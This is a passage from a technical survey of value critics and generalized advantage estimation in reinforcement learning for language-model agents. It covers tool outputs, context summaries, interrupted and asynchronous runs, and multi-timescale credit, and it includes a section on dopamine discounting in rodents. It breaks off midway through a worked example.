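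The critic's preferences can also train a policy. In a second experiment, a separate model predicted the environment's reply to each candidate action, and the critic scored the predicted next states. One round of training toward the preferred actions, without task reward, raised the policy's own success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on majority votes instead had no effect. In their full method, Gao and colleagues give a comparison more weight if comparisons with similar gaps have recently predicted real outcomes well.

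### Critics that reason before scoring

An ordinary critic has to judge a partial answer in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that one pass may not provide enough computation. In theory, some value functions require a long sequence of dependent calculations, which a network of fixed depth probably can't perform in one pass. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so it does not show that judging ordinary mathematics is this difficult.

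Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They froze a policy and trained ordinary critics to predict its success, with ten training runs for each critic size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The larger critics were barely more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between runs.

Their alternative, a generative critic, is a language model that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. The critic scores segments of about 120 tokens instead of every token. To train it, Shan and colleagues first had it imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then reinforced its own reasoning with the reward

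1 − (R − v)²,

where v is the predicted value and R the final reward of the attempt. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true value.

A capable model is not automatically a good critic, because value depends on the policy that will finish the answer. When Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for predictions, its mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. The trained critic, with only 8 billion parameters, had an error of 0.051.

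The generative critic was more accurate than an ordinary critic at every size, and its accuracy improved with size. It also ranked next segments better. The table shows how often each critic chose the best candidate.

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The generative critic's squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, and 49% lower on unfamiliar science questions.

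The effect on the policy was smaller. After training, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9% with the generative critic. Three runs of VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary pretrained critic, scored between 50.4% and 51.2%, and three runs of GRPO scored between 49.5% and 50.2%. The generative critic had only one run, so its lead over VC-PPO is uncertain. Each round of training with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. Its scores are on an eleven-point scale, so a single score can't show a change of less than 0.1.

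### Critics with hidden information

A critic can also improve by receiving information that the policy doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. To judge a move from the unfinished grid alone, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle, but if it receives the solved grid, it only has to compare the move with that grid.

Hidden information must not bias the policy update. The earlier proof about baselines shows that, at λ = 1, it introduces no bias if it is statistically independent of the next token given the text so far.

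Giving the critic information that depends on the token generally biases the update. In the extreme case, a critic that received the attempt's own reward R could predict it exactly, so every advantage would be R − R = 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

| Hidden information | Admissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer or solved puzzle | Yes | It exists before the attempt |
| Independent attempts at the same problem, with their rewards | Yes | The current attempt does not affect them |
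| Current contents of a file the agent has not opened | Yes | The policy chooses its next token without them |
| Later tokens from the same attempt | No | They depend on the token |
| The attempt's own reward or later test results | No | They depend on the token |
| Another attempt that branches off after the token | No | It contains the token |

The entries about the unopened file and the branching attempt are inferences from the condition. The first agrees with *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), which shows that a critic can use any signal that depends on the environment's current state without biasing the update. When λ is below 1, errors in later predictions can still bias the update, as with an ordinary critic.

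Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1, so hidden information could help the policy only by reducing noise. A critic given this information led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic in all four comparisons. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did worse than the group average, though mixing the two baselines reduced this weakness. In a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic was given three other attempts and their rewards instead of a correct answer, and it still beat both an ordinary critic and the group average. All of these experiments used models with 4 billion parameters.

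In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also gave the critic other attempts at the same problem. It normally received one correct and one incorrect attempt, each labelled with its result. If all the other attempts had failed, it received two of them and the correct answer. These attempts came from the groups the policy was already training on, so the method needed no extra samples. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

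| Method | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| VAPO | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| PPO with other attempts shown to the critic | 50.3% | 51.6% |

Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving the critic hidden information in their mathematics experiments. Near the start of an answer, critics with and without this information explained about the same share of the variance in rewards. At the last token, the critic with it explained 97% of the variance, and the critic without it explained 53%. Yet the accuracy of the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096.

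A likely reason is that hidden information, such as a correct answer, helps the critic most once the model has written its own answer and the critic can compare the two. By then, few choices remain that could change the outcome, so better predictions at that point do little to show which earlier step determined the outcome.

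## Value baselines across tool outputs, summaries and interrupted runs

Most of the critics discussed so far evaluated a single unbroken text written entirely by the model. In an agent run, many of the tokens come from tools, a summary may replace the early history when the context fills up, and a crash or turn limit may end the run before the agent finishes the task. The policy may also change several times during a long run. In each case, engineers have to decide which predictions GAE should compare.

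### Tokens the model did not choose

A coding agent's run alternates between actions, which the model writes, and observations, which the environment returns. The policy update leaves out the observation tokens, since the model did not choose them. But ordinary GAE still compares value predictions at every pair of neighbouring tokens, including those inside a 2,000-token test log.

Hou and colleagues change this in single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), their method for training agents. If token t ends one action and token u begins the next, SAO links them directly:

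δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sᵤ) − V̂(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂᵤ.

The text sᵤ includes the tool's whole reply, so GAE uses the critic's prediction after the reply but none of the predictions made partway through it.

One effect is that long tool outputs no longer weaken the credit passed to earlier tokens. If GAE counted every token at λ = 0.95, a 2,000-token log would multiply the credit passing back through it by about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. With SAO's λ for a run of 30,000 model-written tokens, about 0.99998, the same log would remove only 4% of the credit, but 100,000 tool tokens would still remove almost 90%.

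Skipping observations also keeps bad value predictions out of the advantages. The Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, used a similar form of GAE to train Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for office work. They left tool tokens out of the critic's loss, so the critic wasn't trained to predict values there, and GAE does better without those predictions.

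SAO's formula doesn't filter out randomness in the environment's feedback, although Hou and colleagues also argue that it does. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success when it starts a download. The chance rises to 0.8 if the server responds and falls to 0.2 if it times out, and the two are equally likely. At λ = 0, the last token of the command gets an advantage of +0.3 or −0.3, although the command is the same in both cases. This happens because SAO skips the prediction after the command but before the reply. An accurate prediction at that point would still be 0.5, which would give the command an advantage of 0.

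Sometimes the action deserves such credit. When the coding agent opened the file with the bug, its chance of success also rose with the tool's reply, from 0.3 to 0.5. GAE can't separate the effect of a good choice from that of a lucky reply in a single attempt, but with an accurate critic the luck averages out over many attempts.

The tool's reply should still count, much as the light after the lever press helped the rat learn even though the apparatus produced it. This comparison is an inference.

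None of Hou and colleagues' ablations switches back to ordinary GAE, so we don't know how much their modified version helps. At λ = 1 it would make no difference, because every token the model wrote gets an advantage of R − V̂(sₜ) under both versions.

### When a summary replaces the history

Long runs can outgrow the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to continue past this limit. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the model writes a summary of its work. It then continues from a new context that contains the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word. This can happen up to three times in a run.

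The quality of the summaries affects how many tasks an agent solves. Li and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. Depending on the summarizer, the agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software issues.

For training, each stretch of work and each summary becomes a separate segment with its own context. The simplest way to give every segment a reward is to place the run's final reward at the end of each one, but this makes tokens in early segments seem closer to the reward than they were. A token written 100 tokens before the first summary appears to be 100 tokens from the reward, even if the agent wrote another 20,000 tokens before the tests ran. GAE reduces credit with distance, so it gives the final reward too much weight in the early segments.

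CompactionRL corrects this by first computing GAE within each segment and then multiplying the result by

(γλ)ᴺ,

where N is the number of model-written tokens in all later segments. For token i in a segment of n tokens, the final reward then has the weight (γλ)ᴺ⁺ⁿ⁻ⁱ, the same as in one continuous run.

### A two-segment example

Suppose tokens 1 and 2 are a summary, and tokens 3 and 4 are the work that follows. The chance of success is 0.4 until token 2, which records the path of the file to be edited and raises the chance to 0.6. It stays at 0.6 until token 4, when the run succeeds. Let γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, and assume the critic is accurate.

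Exact GAE treats the context after the summary as the next state. The four TD errors are then 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, and token 2 gets an advantage of 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.4, or about 0.52. Placing the final reward at the end of the first segment instead gives token 2 an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. CompactionRL multiplies this by 0.9², because two tokens follow in the later segment, and gets about 0.49.

| Token | Exact GAE | Reward at the end of each segment | With CompactionRL's correction |
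|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2 (file path) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In this attempt, the correction brings the summary's credit closer to the exact result, but it makes the average over successful and failed attempts less accurate. If the run fails, token 2 gets −0.29 with exact GAE, −0.40 without the correction and −0.32 with it. Since 60% of runs that contain the file path succeed, the average credits are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.16 respectively. The true advantage of token 2 is 0.2, so its average credit is right without the correction and too small with it.

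An uncorrected segment uses the observed outcome in place of the critic's later predictions, which gives a noisy but unbiased Monte Carlo estimate of everything after the summary. Li and colleagues describe this as giving early actions too much credit, which is true only relative to GAE's intended fading of credit. Their correction factor restores the right weight for the final reward, but it also shrinks the baseline, which exact GAE does not. The corrected estimate still omits the critic's predictions from later segments.

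The factor is moderate with the settings used in practice. Li and colleagues adapt λ to length with α = 1.5. If the length is that of the whole run, as in Occamy's training, the factor is about e^(−f/1.5), where f is the fraction of model-written tokens in later segments. The first of four equal segments then keeps about 61% of its credit.

The factor can also favour one of two equally good summaries. Suppose each raises the chance of success by 0.2, but half of the run's tokens come after the first summary and 90% come after the second. Their average credits are then about 0.14 and 0.11, so training favours the summary with fewer tokens after it.

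Li and colleagues call their method an approximation. They avoid exact GAE because it passes TD errors from later segments to earlier ones, which would prevent the program from processing segments in parallel. But the critic could still make its predictions in parallel, since only the final sum, which involves one number per token, has to run backward through the segments. The obstacle therefore seems to be how the program batches its work rather than the amount of arithmetic.

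*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) already computes GAE across separate contexts. Its agent operates Android phones in the cloud and keeps only the most recent interactions in context. After a run, the training program puts the steps back in order and applies GAE to the whole run. The runs had at most 32 steps, so the results don't show how well the approach works on runs of 100,000 tokens.

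The Accio Team's report describes both approaches. Its main text treats the context after a summary as the next state, as exact GAE does. Its appendix instead sets the value after each segment to 0 and applies CompactionRL's factor.

### Credit for the summary itself

Another advantage of exact GAE is that it measures how much the summary improved the agent's chances. In the example, this is the TD error of 0.2 at token 2. CompactionRL does not compare the predictions before and after the summary, so it credits the summary from the final reward, which also depends on all the work that followed.

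Even this indirect credit was useful. Li and colleagues compared full training with a version that left summary tokens out of the policy's loss. With GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, training on the summaries raised the score from 64.5% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.7% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during full training, but became shorter when their tokens were left out of the loss.

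In one comparison, an agent trained without summaries hit a database failure but later completed a successful test run. Its summary reported the old failure as the current state, so the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. The agent trained with CompactionRL recorded in its summary which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had damaged it. It then repaired the file and finished the task.

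*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) gives summaries a more direct signal without using a critic. For the actions that followed a summary, it calculates how probable each token would have been if the model still had the full history. A good summary should leave these probabilities almost unchanged, so the difference serves as a penalty on the summary. *RECAP* also trains the later actions to match what the model would do with the full history.

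With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8% with GRPO to 51.1%, and on BrowseComp-Plus from 58.2% to 62.8%. The penalty on summaries had little effect on its own (47.9% and 56.7%). Training only the later actions gave 47.1% and 60.3%. Better credit for the summary therefore seems to help mainly when the agent also learns to use it.

The method rewards a summary for preserving behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was good. If the agent had misread an error message, a summary that removed the mistake would change its behaviour and receive a penalty. An accurate critic would reward that summary for raising the chance of success. This comparison is an inference, and no experiment described here trains summaries on that change in value. *SuffiCE* (2026) adds denser supervision for summaries, but it too starts from GRPO.

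### Runs that stop early

A run can also end without a final reward, for example when a phone crashes halfway through a task. GAE still requires a value after the last token, usually the critic's prediction at the point where the run stopped.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 at the start of a run and 0.6 when the phone crashes. At λ = 1, the first token's advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if the critic's last prediction replaces the missing final reward. If the program counts the crash as a failure, with value 0, the advantage is −0.2. If the critic is accurate, using its prediction is better, because the agent had made progress and didn't cause the crash.

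Beechey and colleagues found the opposite in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight phone tasks and compared the two rules for runs that external problems had cut short. The agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate with a value of 0. They suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable prediction.

The result probably depends on the tasks. Beechey and colleagues chose tasks on which the model initially succeeded only some of the time. If the true chance of success when a run is cut off is 0.1, a value of 0 is off by only 0.1, while a critic that predicts 0.6 is off by 0.5. On tasks that the agent nearly always completes, a value of 0 would be far too low. Using 0 also penalizes long runs, since they have more time to crash.

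A limit on turns or tokens is different. If the agent will face the same limit in use and unfinished work counts as a failure, the true value at the cutoff is 0. The limit can greatly affect results. The same trained version of GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when it could not summarize its work and 66.4% when it could summarize up to three times. Near such a limit, the critic also needs the number of remaining turns as an input, because the same half-finished patch has a lower value with two turns left than with fifty.

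The Accio Team excluded runs with infrastructure failures from training. This avoids inventing a reward for those runs, but if long runs crash more often, they will be underrepresented in the remaining data.

Engineers can also avoid cutting some runs short. Beechey and colleagues update the policy after every 256 steps across all phones, when some tasks are still in progress. They leave these runs out of training until they finish, rather than cutting them and bootstrapping from the critic. The data are older by the time they are used, but this did little harm, as agents reached similar success rates with 8, 16 and 32 phones even though more phones meant more old data.

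In the same study, the policy collapsed immediately when the critic started with random weights. As in Qi and colleagues' test, the critic's predictions could fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Training the critic for 30 steps before changing the policy prevented the collapse. Starting the value head at a prediction of 0.1 everywhere also prevented it, and learning was faster because the policy didn't have to wait. Beechey and colleagues still recommend combining the two, in case 0.1 is a poor starting guess.

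In this test, then, avoiding large errors mattered more at first than telling good steps from bad ones.

### Policies that change during a run

Agent runs vary widely in length. If a training program waits for the slowest run before each update, much of its hardware sits idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the policy as runs finish. By the time a long run ends, the policy may have changed several times, so the run's data may be stale, meaning that they include decisions the current policy would no longer make.

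GRPO makes the problem worse because it needs the rewards of a whole group. A run that finishes in ten minutes may have to wait an hour for the slowest attempt at the same task. SAO uses a single attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it ends. It has no group average to use as a baseline, which is the main reason it uses a critic.

SAO also limits the effect of stale tokens. For each token, it computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. In coding runs, a token contributes to the policy update only if this ratio is between 0.2 and 4. PPO's usual clipping is weaker. If a token has a negative advantage and has become ten times as probable since the model wrote it, SAO drops its update, but PPO leaves the update unclipped and multiplies it by ten.

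The values that the critic estimates change with the policy, so SAO updates the critic twice for each policy update. After about 400 training steps, the critic with two updates per policy update explained clearly more of the variance in rewards than a critic with one. This suggests that its estimates tracked the overall success rate better, but not that they distinguished the decisive steps from the others.

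Hou and colleagues also found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's. The large gradients came mainly from the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. SAO freezes these layers in the critic and trains the mixture-of-experts layers, which pass each token through a few of many small subnetworks. Hou and colleagues suspect that, after earlier training, the attention layers can already pick out the relevant parts of the text.

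They tested both choices on two sets of competition mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| No frozen layers | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The second critic update helped more on BeyondAIME, and freezing the attention layers helped almost only on AIME. AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so the 6.7-point difference on it is equivalent to two problems. The version without a critic used the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem as its baseline. It scored 80.4% and 53.3%, about the same as the starting model.

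Dropping stale tokens can still leave outdated advantages, a problem that Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call advantage staleness in *COPC*. They point out that a token's advantage depends on what happened after it, and an older policy wrote that continuation. Suppose an agent made a good plan but failed because it misused a test command. If later training has corrected this habit, the plan would now succeed more often, but its advantage still reflects the old failure.

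Their remedy gives each later TD error a weight:

Âₜ = δₜ + Σⱼ (γλ)ʲ⁻ᵗ ρ̄ⱼ δⱼ, with j running from t + 1 to T.

Here ρ̄ⱼ is the ratio of token j's current probability to its old probability, limited to a range around 1. If the current policy has become less likely to misuse the command, the TD error at that mistake counts less against the plan. When all the weights equal 1, the formula is ordinary GAE.

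Hu and colleagues kept the token masking from SAO and changed only this part. Average accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.3% on mathematics with tools and from 40.8% to 44.6% on search questions. In the search experiment, training with ordinary GAE deteriorated sharply towards the end, while the corrected version remained stable. The corrected version also remained stable in mathematics, even with data up to 64 policy updates old. These experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that stale data affects most in practice.

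The correction works only if the critic's prediction changes where the mistake occurs. If the prediction stays flat when the agent misuses the command, the TD error there is 0 and reweighting it has no effect. The failure then appears in a later TD error, at a token that the current policy may be just as likely to write as the earlier policy was.

### How much of the gain comes from the critic

SAO changes several things at once, so its lead over GRPO does not measure the value of a critic alone. Hou and colleagues' results on four mathematics tests can be used to roughly separate the critic's effect from that of the other changes. The averages in this table are calculated from their scores.

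| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.6% |
| GRPO | 67.7% |
| GRPO with SAO's token masking | 79.6% |
| SAO with token masking only | 80.9% |
| Full SAO | 83.6% |

About 12 of the 16 points between GRPO and SAO came from masking stale tokens, which doesn't require a critic. GRPO without the masking collapsed after about 160 steps, and its score is from before the collapse. The fourth row appears to be SAO with a critic but without the improvements to the critic's training. If so, switching from groups to single attempts with a critic added only about 1 point, and training the critic better added another 3.

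On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model solved 23.0% of tasks, GRPO with masking solved 27.0%, and SAO solved 29.8%. SAO's lead over GRPO is about 14 of 500 tasks, and it includes the benefit of fresher data and more varied batches. Each SAO batch contained 128 different tasks, while each GRPO batch contained 16 tasks with eight attempts each. Hou and colleagues did not repeat the separate tests of critic updates and frozen layers on coding tasks.

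Hu and colleagues found more mixed results. Their version of SAO scored 47.9% in mathematics, compared with 46.4% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but on search questions it scored 39.8% to DAPO's 41.3%. They used several attempts per task for their critic-based methods, so the comparison tested SAO's masking more than its full design.

Li and colleagues compared CompactionRL with SUPO, which has no critic, by training GLM-4.5-Air with both methods. SUPO also trains the agent and its summaries together, but it uses group baselines and gives every segment of a run the same advantage. Li and colleagues then removed parts of CompactionRL. They averaged each score over three evaluations and used 200 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

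| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| Without equal weight for every token | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Without the correction for later segments | 63.0% | 22.5% |

CompactionRL beat SUPO by 4.6 and 4.9 points. Even with its critic, though, CompactionRL barely improved on the starting model and scored below SUPO on SWE-bench Verified when the loss gave every segment equal weight regardless of length. Equal weighting makes a run with three summaries count more than a run with none, and a token in a short summary count more than one in a long stretch of work.

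Removing the correction for later segments lowered scores by 3.4 and 3.7 points, although the uncorrected advantages have the right average when the critic is accurate. The correction may help because it shrinks the early segments' advantages and therefore their noise, which is largest when the most work remains. It may also act as a mild preference for finishing sooner. Li and colleagues did not test exact GAE, which would help separate these explanations.

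The Accio Team used both methods for the last stage of Occamy's training. This stage raised the score on Claw-Eval, a set of office tasks, from 79.2 to 82.2, and the score on WildClawBench from 48.3 to 49.2. On AutomationBench, which tests work across several applications, the score fell from 29.0 to 27.6. The team did not run a version of this stage without a critic. They also report that SAO usually needed a long period of critic training before the policy could learn stably.

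The largest known use of SAO was in training GLM-5.2. Li and colleagues state that the model's developers also used CompactionRL. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes the change as a switch to PPO with a critic that judges each attempt individually. SemiAnalysis lists SAO with summaries among the notable techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

But other parts of the method are older than the critic. *GLM-5* (2026), the February report on an earlier model in the series, already describes asynchronous training and the two-sided limit on token ratios. The developer's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, says GLM-5.2 also has a new architecture and a context of one million tokens. So we can't tell from its improvement over earlier models how much the critic contributed, and neither the SAO paper nor the CompactionRL paper reports a version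 of GLM-5.2 trained without a critic.

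## Credit at several timescales

The GAE variants described so far apply a single λ within each run, and most set γ to 1. But an agent makes decisions on at least two timescales, since it chooses individual tokens and also actions that take many tokens, such as opening a file. Animals also act on many timescales, from a single movement to an hour-long search for food. Recent recordings suggest that their dopamine signals discount future rewards at several rates at once.

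### Faster and slower regions of the striatum

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, used a fluorescent sensor and optical fibres to measure dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum. The ventral part, which includes the nucleus accumbens, lies below the dorsomedial and dorsolateral parts. The dorsolateral part helps control brief, habitual movements.

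In one experiment, five rats heard tones signaling that a sugar pellet would probably arrive after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In every region measured, dopamine rose most at the tone for the shortest delay. This response was only slightly smaller than the response to an unannounced pellet in the ventral striatum, but much smaller in the dorsolateral striatum. Curves fitted to the responses showed the fastest discounting in the dorsolateral striatum and the slowest in the ventral striatum. Memory for past rewards was also shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral striatum.

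A region that responds weakly to a tone has probably still learned what the tone predicts. In another experiment, tones signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a pellet about three seconds later. Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose little at any tone, but its response to the pellet was smaller after the 75% tone, so the region had learned to expect the pellet.

Responses in the ventral striatum were slow to differ between the tones, and after 15 days the response to the tone that never led to food was still positive. A long horizon could explain this. Trials were only 15 to 30 seconds apart, so over several minutes every tone was followed by some food.

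Mohebi and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a small artificial network whose three parts discounted with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. They chose these values for the simulation rather than measuring the rats' horizons. The network learned with PPO, and its advantage was the sum of three GAE estimates, each with its own γ.

### Neurons with their own discount factors

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that single dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain differ in how their responses to a cue change with the delay before a reward. Eight mice smelled four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others' responses declined gradually as the delay grew.

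The researchers fitted a discount curve to each of 50 neurons. Exponential curves fitted better than hyperbolic ones, and the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, a reward loses half its value every 1.2 seconds. A neuron one standard deviation above the average has a factor of 0.77, which halves the value every 2.7 seconds. Even for that neuron, food 20 seconds away is worth about half a percent as much as food now.

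In a second task, mice moved through a virtual corridor and received water at the end. As the reward approached, activity rose steadily in some dopamine neurons, fell in others, and changed direction in a third group. Different discount factors can produce all three patterns because the TD error depends on whether the predicted value grows faster than discounting shrinks it. The estimated discount factors in this task averaged 0.42 per second.

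For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two estimates of the discount factor had a rank correlation of 0.45, so a neuron's discount factor seems to be partly a stable property of the cell. The estimates did not correlate with how the mice's licking changed with delay, so the link to behaviour is less clear.

### What a second discount rate reveals

A single discounted value doesn't distinguish a reward's size from its delay. Suppose cue A predicts one drop of water after 1 second, and cue B predicts four drops after 3 seconds. One neuron discounts by a factor of 0.5 per second and another by a factor of 0.9.

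| Cue | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one drop after 1 s | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| B: four drops after 3 s | 0.5 | 2.92 | 5.83 |

The first neuron can't distinguish the cues. But the ratio between the two neurons' values is (0.9/0.5)ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ, where t is the delay in seconds, because the size of the reward cancels out. So a ratio of 5.83 means a delay of 3 seconds, and dividing 2.92 by 0.9³ gives the reward size of four drops.

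The ratio can be useful before learning is complete. For example, it is already correct when both values have reached half their final level. When rewards could come at several different times, separating them requires more discount rates.

Masset and colleagues used a version of this calculation to recover the delays from the recorded neurons. It was more accurate than a model with a single discount factor for the three longer delays, but not for the 0.6-second delay. Knowing the delay can also improve choices. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Masset and colleagues simulated a maze with small random rewards and two large fixed ones. An agent with one discount rate chose correctly 83% of the time, and an agent with two rates did so 94% of the time.

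Discounting at several rates could also explain why animals and people often discount hyperbolically, with value falling at a steep rate at first and a slower rate later. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed that many exponential discounters can together produce this pattern. If an animal averages the values from the two neurons above, a reward loses 30% of its value over the first second of delay but 10% of its remaining value over the eleventh.

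### Fading memories as a rival explanation

Responses can also shrink with delay if the brain slowly forgets the values it has learned. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, simulated this by shrinking every learned value by a fraction κ at each time step:

V(s) ← (1 − κ)V(s).

Suppose a reward of 1 comes five steps after a cue, with γ = 1, a learning rate of 0.15 and κ = 0.01. These are settings from their simulations. Each trial has to replace the learned value that has faded since the last one, so the TD errors never disappear. Once learning settles, the errors rise steadily toward the reward, at about 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.26 over the five steps. The value at the cue settles at 0.24 instead of 1. With one step between cue and reward, that value would be 0.94. An experimenter could mistake this difference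 for discounting, although the model does not discount.

Kato and Morita propose that values fade more in the medial striatum and little or not at all in the lateral striatum. They cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the head of the caudate, part of the striatum, learned values quickly but lost them by the next day, while neurons in the tail learned over several days. They found no direct evidence that the relevant synapses weaken in this way.

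Their gradient also doesn't fit the rat experiment with delayed pellets very well. On its own, stronger fading in medial regions should make responses there shrink most with delay, but the steepest loss was in the dorsolateral striatum. Fading explains the rise in dopamine more easily than it explains the responses to the tones. A break without trials could help distinguish the two accounts, since fading, unlike discounting, would weaken the next response to a familiar cue.

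### Counting turns instead of tokens

Mohebi and colleagues suggest that faster brain regions may discount faster because they discount value at every change of state. If each change multiplies value by 0.9, a region that changes state once a second keeps 90% of the value after one second, while one that changes ten times a second keeps 35%.

The same arithmetic applies to λ. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies λ once per turn instead of once per token. It treats the entire response as one action, and the critic predicts value just before the response begins. GAE's formulas stay the same, with turns in place of tokens, and every token in a response gets that turn's advantage. The update doesn't use predictions from the middle of a response, so errors in them can't affect it.

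The table is for a run of 30 turns in which the model writes 500 tokens per turn. It shows the share of a TD error at the end of turn 30 that reaches the end of an earlier turn.

| Setting | Turn 29 | Turn 20 | Turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, λ = 0.95 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹² | 10⁻³²³ |
| Per token, λ = 0.99996 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Per turn, λ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Per turn, λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 (Turn-PPO) | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.035 |
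| Per turn, λ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0015 |

With λ = 0.95 per token, almost no credit reaches even the previous turn. But in the second row, which follows the length-adaptive rule in SAO, credit reaches further back than in any of the turn-level settings. Counting turns is therefore not needed for credit to reach far back. It mainly stops long responses from weakening credit more than short ones do. An accurate critic can also credit an early turn directly, however small λ is.

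Li and colleagues tested Turn-PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares and can't undo a bad move. On Sokoban, average reward rose from 1.93 with token-level PPO to 2.29 with Turn-PPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 2.90 to 3.74 for a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO crashed for both models. On WebShop, Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO was only 0.01 to 0.03.

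Turn-PPO states that token-level PPO needs γ = λ = 1 because even a tiny reduction would keep credit from reaching early tokens. A value of 0.95 would do this, but λ = 0.9999 would still carry 22% of the credit across 15,000 tokens. Turn-PPO also limits updates differently from token-level PPO. It compares the probability of the whole response before and after an update, and blocks the update for the whole response if the change is too large. Some of its gain may come from this stricter limit.

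### Combining turn and token credit

A turn can contain both a good idea and a blunder, and Turn-PPO gives them equal credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, therefore train a critic with two value heads. One predicts value before each turn and the other before each token. VETTA computes GAE separately for each head and combines the results for token j of turn k:

Aₖ,ⱼ = Aₖ(turn) + α × [Aₖ,ⱼ(token) − average token advantage in turn k].

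Subtracting the average makes the token terms add up to zero within a turn, so the turn advantage sets the average credit and the token advantages only redistribute it among the tokens. The turn head uses γ = λ = 0.95, and the token head uses 1 for both.

These settings have a consequence that is easy to miss. With γ = λ = 1, the reward still to come is the same for every token in the turn, so subtracting the average removes it and leaves

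average prediction in the turn − prediction before token j.

The differences within a turn therefore depend entirely on the critic, whose predictions within an answer were often unreliable in the mathematics audits.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use almost the same combination, but with one value head and two λs. Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO) first computes turn-level GAE with λ = 0.8. Within each turn it then computes

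Aₜ,ᵢ(local) = Σⱼ 0.95ʲ⁻ⁱ δₜ,ⱼ, with j running from i to the last token of turn t.

This sum stops at the end of the turn. MPO subtracts the sum's average over the turn and adds the remainder to the turn advantage. It uses γ = 1 throughout and trains the critic on the final reward.

Suppose a turn has 500 tokens and a turn advantage of 0.2. The critic's prediction is 0.3 until token 250 raises it to 0.5, where it stays. With α = 1, the two methods give these advantages:

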